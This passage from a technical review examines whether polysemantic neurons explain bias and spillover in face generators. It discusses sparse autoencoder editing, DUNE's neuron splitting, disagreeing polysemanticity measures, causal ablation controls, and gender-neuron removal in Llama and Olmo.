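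Another of their experiments shows that features with similar meanings can have different side effects. Two features in neighbouring layers both responded to reflections. Suppressing the earlier one weakened or removed a reflection in 44 images, and the reflecting surface stayed intact in 38 of them. Suppressing the later one weakened or removed a reflection in 48 images, but the surface stayed intact in only 18.

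Xu and colleagues suggest that one reason such differences can arise is that D-Scope chooses an entry based on what activates it, but the side effects depend on what the entry's direction adds to the network. Their comparison of single entries with a dense direction also gave different results across models. The table shows the improvement in the target region and the change elsewhere, both multiplied by 1,000. The ranges cover 15 dictionaries, with each entry chosen by contrasting two phrases.

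| Model | Improvement: dense / single entry | Change elsewhere: dense / single entry |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 / 25.6–33.4 | 147 / 153–176 |
| SANA teacher | 34.8 / 25.0–30.0 | 219 / 230–255 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 / 16.2–22.6 | 60 / 47–56 |

In both SANA models, single entries from every dictionary improved the target less and caused more change elsewhere than the dense direction did. In Nitro, single entries also improved the target less but caused less change elsewhere, so neither approach is clearly better. The dense direction used information from the desired image, but if separating features were enough to keep edits local, single entries shouldn't have caused more change elsewhere for a smaller improvement in the SANA models.

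### Which coupling goes and which stays

Separating features seems to remove some of the spillover between traits that don't need to change together. DiffLens's pictures show faces that keep their smiles, glasses or pose while their gender changes. But we don't know how much of this comes from dealing with polysemantic neurons. Some of it could come from leaving correlated traits out of the edit, which could help even if the neurons weren't polysemantic.

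The remaining couplings have different causes. Hair and facial hair stay linked to gender because they help determine how a classifier labels a face. The side pose stays linked to age and gender at least partly because the generator often generates older men in that pose. Some other links may connect separate features, such as those for stop signs and red, and some may exist only in the autoencoder's dictionary.

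For sensitive attributes, the dictionary is the easiest of these to check. Researchers could keep the generator the same and train a second autoencoder on faces chosen so that pose, age and gender are uncorrelated. If changing the old pose entry affected age or gender but changing the new one did not, the first dictionary had probably merged pose with those attributes. If the side effects remained with dictionaries of several sizes, the link would more likely be in the generator itself.

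## What a neuron-level explanation can and cannot establish

Suppose researchers found a neuron in a face generator that responded to both men and glasses. This would support the shared-neuron explanation less than it seems to. The neuron might have little effect on the picture, and another measure of polysemanticity might not identify it. We might also be able to build a generator that produces the same pictures without that neuron.

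### The same function from different neurons

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, split polysemantic neurons into purer parts without changing what the network computes. For each neuron, the method works as follows:

1. Collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each input, calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributed, by multiplying that unit's activation by its weight.
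3. Group the inputs with similar patterns of contributions, and treat each group as a concept.
4. Replace the neuron with one subunit per group. Each incoming weight goes to the subunits whose groups rely on it most, or is split equally among all of them if there is no clear winner.
5. Add the subunits together and pass the total to the rest of the network.

In an invented example, a neuron receives input from three units. One is active for men and has a weight of 2, one is active for glasses and has a weight of 3, and one is active for every face and has a weight of 1. DUNE might give the first subunit weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the second subunit weights of 0, 3 and 0.5. If each active unit has an activation of 1, we get:

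| Face | First subunit | Second subunit | Original neuron | Total with the second subunit off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with glasses | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Man without glasses | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Woman with glasses | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Woman without glasses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The subunits always add up to the original neuron because their weights add up to the original weights. In DINOv2, an image-recognition network, the subunits responded to more coherent sets of images than the original neurons did, and classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Replacing the activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction lowered accuracy by up to 7 points.

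Splitting every polysemantic neuron in a face generator this way would not change the face it produces from any starting noise. If 30 of 100 faces looked male before, 30 would look male afterwards, and the same faces would wear glasses. Two generators can therefore have the same output skew and sample association even though one has many more polysemantic neurons, so we can't tell how biased a generator is by counting them.

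Supporters of the shared-neuron explanation can reasonably reply that DUNE adds the subunits back together, so later layers still receive one number that mixes gender and glasses. We could try to avoid this sum by connecting each subunit directly to the next layer. If only weights lie between the two layers, the output stays the same, but both subunits need the same outgoing weights, so they still affect the same later units in the same proportions. If a ReLU follows the sum, connecting the subunits separately can change the output. For subunits at 3 and −2, the ReLU of the total is 1, but applying the ReLU to each subunit first gives 3 + 0 = 3.

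The reply shows that the mixing can survive when every subunit is monosemantic, but it also changes the explanation from polysemanticity to interference, meaning that later layers can't separate gender from glasses using what they receive. A polysemantic neuron need not cause interference if other neurons supply the missing information.

Splitting neurons does make a difference to editing. Bağcı and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures. To remove a cake from a description, they found the units that most favoured answering "yes" to a question about whether the image contained a cake, then suppressed them. They tested 2,955 combinations of image and object at many strengths. The settings below removed the target about equally often:

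| What they suppressed | Target removed | Other objects kept in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 55% | 41% |
| Features from the Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 53% | 60% |
| DUNE subunits | 54% | 67% |

This looks like strong evidence that polysemantic neurons make edits less precise, but the edits also differed in strength. DUNE's subunits were set to zero, while the original neurons and the autoencoder features had to be set to minus half their maximum activation. Setting the original neurons to zero removed the target at most 19% of the time. Some of the damage may therefore have come from pushing activations outside their normal range.

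Any edit to DUNE's subunits is also an edit to the original neurons. In the invented example, switching off the second subunit has the same effect as lowering the original neuron by 3.5 for faces with glasses and by 0.5 for the others. An editor could make the same change without splitting the neuron. The subunits are useful because they show how much to change the neuron for each face.

Bağcı and colleagues did not run DUNE on an image generator. DUNE currently handles only linear layers and 1 × 1 convolutions, so it could be applied to the feed-forward layers of a diffusion transformer but not to most of the convolutions in a U-Net, which are larger. The researchers leave attention heads to future work.

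### Measures that disagree

Deciding whether a neuron is polysemantic requires a way to judge whether the things it responds to are related. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) used an earlier version of DUNE's approach. They took the 100 images that most activated each neuron in a late layer of an image classifier, calculated which earlier neurons were responsible, and divided the images into clusters, usually two. Each cluster became a "virtual" neuron, although the network stayed the same.

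Dividing a neuron's images into two clusters doesn't show that the neuron has two concepts, because the procedure produces two clusters for any neuron. Dreyer and colleagues therefore used CLIP to measure how different the clusters looked. The images for the lipstick and wild boar neuron split clearly, but another neuron's images split into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on bird wings. Whether that neuron is polysemantic depends on whether we count "white spots" as one concept.

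Gupta and Kumar tried to make the decision more objective with their Polysemanticity Index. For each channel, they take the 50 image patches that activate it most and sort them into two to five clusters. They then calculate three scores: how well separated the clusters are (S), how well they match the images' class labels (Q), and how clearly CLIP can match each one to a single description (D). Each score is compared with what chance would produce and converted to a number between 0 and 1, and the index is the product:

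PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

A channel at chance level on all three scores gets a combined score of 0.5³, or 0.125. A channel needs high values on all three to get a high combined score.

The result still depends on the text encoder and the number of patches used. When Gupta and Kumar recalculated D for 200 channels with a different CLIP text encoder, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.21. Channels whose concepts were clearly distinct under one encoder often had less distinct concepts under the other. Rankings based on 10 patches had a correlation of about 0.2 with those based on 50, and even rankings based on 40 patches had a correlation of only about 0.4 with them.

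The chance level for S also has a problem. Gupta and Kumar say they estimate it by randomly rotating the patches' CLIP embeddings. But a rotation leaves all the distances between embeddings unchanged, so the clusters should be just as well separated afterwards. It is hard to see how this method could lead to their reported result that S perfectly separates real channels from chance.

The index may also be biased towards later layers. Two of its three scores are higher when clusters match object classes or have clear names. In the earlier layer, the highest-scoring channels responded to things like fur, stripes and arches, which appear across many classes. A channel that responded to both stripes and arches could therefore score lower than one that responded to both dog faces and car wheels, even if the two were equally polysemantic.

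Bağcı and colleagues' comparison shows how much the choice of measure can matter even within one network. All of these scores are for DINOv2, and higher is better:

| Units | Preferred by vision-language judges | Similarity of top images, by DINOv2 | Similarity of top images, by CLIP | Predictability from one concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 43% | 36.2 | 59.9 | 10.5 |
| PCA directions | 54% | 33.0 | 62.8 | 14.5 |
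| Semi-NMF directions | 78% | 51.2 | 55.9 | 25.7 |
| DUNE subunits | 67% | 64.9 | 68.0 | 34.1 |

PCA and Semi-NMF are two standard ways of finding directions in activations. The judges rated Semi-NMF's units the most coherent of all, but those units were less coherent than the original neurons when measured with CLIP. PCA directions were more coherent than the original neurons when measured with CLIP, but less coherent when measured with DINOv2. DUNE scored better than the original neurons on every measure, so some comparisons are less uncertain, but small differences between methods mean little.

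For faces, there is another difficulty. PURE and the Polysemanticity Index both start from the strongest activations. In the invented example above, the neuron responds to men and to glasses, but its strongest activations all come from men with glasses. Every top image would show the same kind of person, so clustering might find only one concept. These methods are good at finding neurons for lipstick and wild boars, which rarely appear together, and may miss neurons that link traits often found in the same face. DUNE is less exposed to this because it can use hundreds of thousands of activations per neuron. (Dravid and colleagues' vision-language judge was also sensitive to how many images it saw.)

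### Responding to a concept and causing it

A neuron can respond to glasses without helping to draw them. It might have almost no influence on later layers, and become active because other neurons have already determined that the face will have glasses.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how often this kind of gap arises with sparse autoencoder features. It selected 600 features strongly associated with a concept and had enough data to test 405 of them. Intervening on the feature had the expected effect on the concept for 45% of those tested, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. A strong association is therefore useful evidence of a causal role, but more than half of the tested features failed. Some of these may have had effects the test could not detect.

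Conversely, a unit isn't necessarily specific to a concept just because removing it affects that concept. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives an example using attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer. Removing the five heads, out of 144, that mattered most for a copying task increased the error on that task by 0.412, compared with an average of 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. But it also increased the error on an arithmetic task by about 0.27. The difference between the two increases, 0.139, was within the range for random heads (−0.130 to 0.163), so although the five heads clearly mattered for copying, the experiment didn't show that their effect was specific to it.

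The same could happen in a face generator. If a neuron helps to draw faces in general, switching it off might change gender, age and glasses together. These changes could be mistaken for evidence of polysemanticity when switching off the neuron had only damaged the face.

To claim that particular neurons link gender to glasses, researchers would need several controls:

- Random neurons: repeat the edit many times on the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses random neurons matched in this way, and in one of its studies also uses very active neurons that are expected to have little effect.
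- Matched edit size: choose controls that change the activations by as much as the real edit does. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each feature with five others of similar size at the same positions. Its features still did more damage than the controls, even among those with the weakest activations, so size alone couldn't explain the result.
- Unrelated traits: measure things that should not change, such as background colour, as well as gender and glasses.
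- An unedited run: measure how much the results vary when nothing has been edited. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* ignores interactions smaller than three times this variation, and sets its rules before each step.

The size of an edit can be measured by how much it changes the generator's activations or by how much it changes gender in the images. To test whether certain neurons affect gender at all, the control edits should change the activations by the same amount. A comparison of how much spillover two methods cause should instead have both methods change gender by the same amount.

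Some experiments on image generators include partial controls. Without FairFlow's test on random layers, the selected layers would have looked much more important than they were. DiffLens's comparison with the most active units helps rule out activity as the reason for its results, but those units can also affect gender, so they cannot replace random ones as a control.

Removing a neuron can also make it look less important than it is. If two neurons help to draw glasses and either is enough, removing only one has no visible effect. Researchers would have to remove both to discover what they do.

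### One layer and many time steps

DiffLens analyzes only the bottleneck and treats all the time steps together. This is a practical choice, but it limits what the results can show about where gender and glasses become linked.

Suppose an earlier layer already combines gender and glasses, so that whatever makes a face male also makes glasses more likely. The bottleneck could then have a separate monosemantic neuron for each trait, and the two would still be active together. A researcher who looked only at the bottleneck would find no polysemantic neurons and might wrongly conclude that neurons in the generator don't mix the two traits.

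Combining data from different time steps can make a neuron look more or less polysemantic than it is. Early steps determine the broad layout of a picture and later ones add detail, so a neuron might respond to the shape of a man's head in early steps and to the frames of glasses in later ones. It would look polysemantic in the combined data, even though it would respond to only one thing at any one step. An editor could change the head without adding glasses by intervening early.

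Adding scores across steps, as DiffLens does, can also hide a feature's effects. A feature that raises the male score by 3 in early steps and lowers it by 3 in later ones gets a total of zero, the same as a feature that does nothing. DiffLens wouldn't select it, even though changing it at one stage could have a large effect.

Researchers could check for these problems by repeating the measurements at several layers and in separate groups of time steps. If the same neurons mixed the same traits throughout, researchers could reasonably call them polysemantic without specifying when. Otherwise, they would need to specify the layer and time steps for any claim about shared neurons.

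### What counts as a gender neuron

A neuron is usually called a "gender neuron" if changing it changes a classifier's gender label, so the definition depends on the classifier. Suppose one classifier gives short hair a weight of 0.7 and a square jaw a weight of 0.3, and labels a face male if the total is above 0.5. Another reverses the weights. A neuron that shortens hair would change the first classifier's label but not the second's. The same neuron in the same generator would then be a gender neuron in one study and a hair neuron in the other.

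The StyleGAN2 channel that changed apparent gender but rarely changed a classifier's label may be a real example.

Mistakes by the classifier can also look like spillover. Suppose it labels 20 in every 100 young people as old when they put on glasses. An edit that added glasses to 100 young faces and changed nothing else would then appear to have aged 20 of them. Researchers could blame a polysemantic neuron for the classifier's error. The problem is worse if they use the same classifier to choose the neurons and to evaluate the edit, because the same mistake affects both steps.

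Researchers could test the age classifier by adding glasses to real photographs with ordinary image-editing software and seeing whether the predicted age changes. Any change would be the classifier's error, which they could allow for when measuring the generator. They could also compare classifiers trained on different data, or ask people to judge the edited faces.

Better classifiers wouldn't remove the dependence entirely. If Shi and colleagues had sorted faces into a different set of genders and races, they might have selected different neurons. We can establish only that a neuron affects how a particular classifier labels a face, or how a particular group of people perceives it.

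### Removing gender neurons from language models

In words, unlike in faces, it is easy to separate gender that is part of the meaning, as in "woman", from gender that is only a stereotype, as in "nurse". Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, used this difference to test whether removing neurons linked to gender bias also damages what they call factual gender, such as the association between "she" and "woman".

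They studied two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. They gave the models prompts such as one asking for the gender of a "nurturing person", and used integrated gradients, the method DiffLens uses to choose features, to find the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers. They then switched off the top 10 or 50 of these neurons. The table shows the probability of the expected answer as a share of the combined probability of that answer, the opposite gender and a neutral word.

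| Model | Change to 50 neurons | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama | Set to zero | 47.0% | 79.9% |
| Llama | Set to their average | 61.5% | 88.2% |
| Llama | Random neurons set to zero | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama | Neurons found only with stereotyped prompts set to zero | 68.0% | 91.8% |
| Olmo | None | 63.7% | 90.1% |
| Olmo | Set to zero | 56.3% | 82.8% |
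| Olmo | Set to their average | 49.8% | 57.5% |

Removing the neurons reduced stereotyped answers in both models but also made factual answers less reliable. In Llama, most of the lost probability on stereotyped prompts went to the neutral word, so someone who tested only for stereotypes could call the removal a success. But on sentences with clear clues to gender, the gap between the probabilities of masculine and feminine words fell from 45.6 to 15.3 points.

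The size of the damage depended heavily on how Veloso and Schütze removed the neurons. Setting them to zero did more harm to factual answers in Llama, while setting them to their average did much more harm in Olmo. Both methods can produce activations that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from the edit itself.

Random neurons had no significant effect, which shows that the selected ones mattered. But the comparison doesn't appear to match the neurons for activity, and a typical random neuron may have been almost inactive. The result for neurons found only with stereotyped prompts has a similar weakness. It suggests that the important neurons serve both kinds of gender, but the neurons left after excluding the shared ones may simply be less important.

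Veloso and Schütze also compared circuits, the smallest sets of connections that could do most of a task on their own. In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender from stereotypes could fully replace the one for inferring it from pronouns, but the pronoun circuit recovered only 42% of performance on the stereotype task. The two tasks clearly share some mechanisms, but the stereotype circuit may have worked for both because it was larger. In the middle layers, the circuits relied mainly on attention in Llama and on feed-forward components in Olmo, so examining feed-forward neurons alone would reveal more about Olmo than about Llama.

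None of this requires polysemantic neurons. "The woman" and "the nurse" can both lead a model to write "she", and a neuron that makes "she" more likely would contribute in both cases. One Olmo neuron, for example, favours words such as "spokesman" and "handsome" at one end and "she", "her" and "woman" at the other. It seems to represent a single concept, gender. Removing it would affect both factual and stereotyped answers because both use that concept.

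The experiments therefore show that neurons can tie two behaviours together without being polysemantic. They don't show that neurons tie gender to something unrelated, such as glasses. They also cover only English text and two fairly small models, and we can't assume the amount of damage would be similar in an image generator.

The closest equivalent in text-to-image models is the difference between "a nurse" and "a male nurse". If a method makes nurses less likely to be women, the model should still draw a man when the prompt asks for one. Prompt Debias failed a test like this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it changed text embeddings instead of neurons. Researchers could apply the lesson from *GKnow* by suppressing the neurons that make nurses female when the prompt gives no gender, then checking both "a male nurse" and "a female nurse". Face generators without prompts have no equivalent,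 because nobody specifies which gender to draw.
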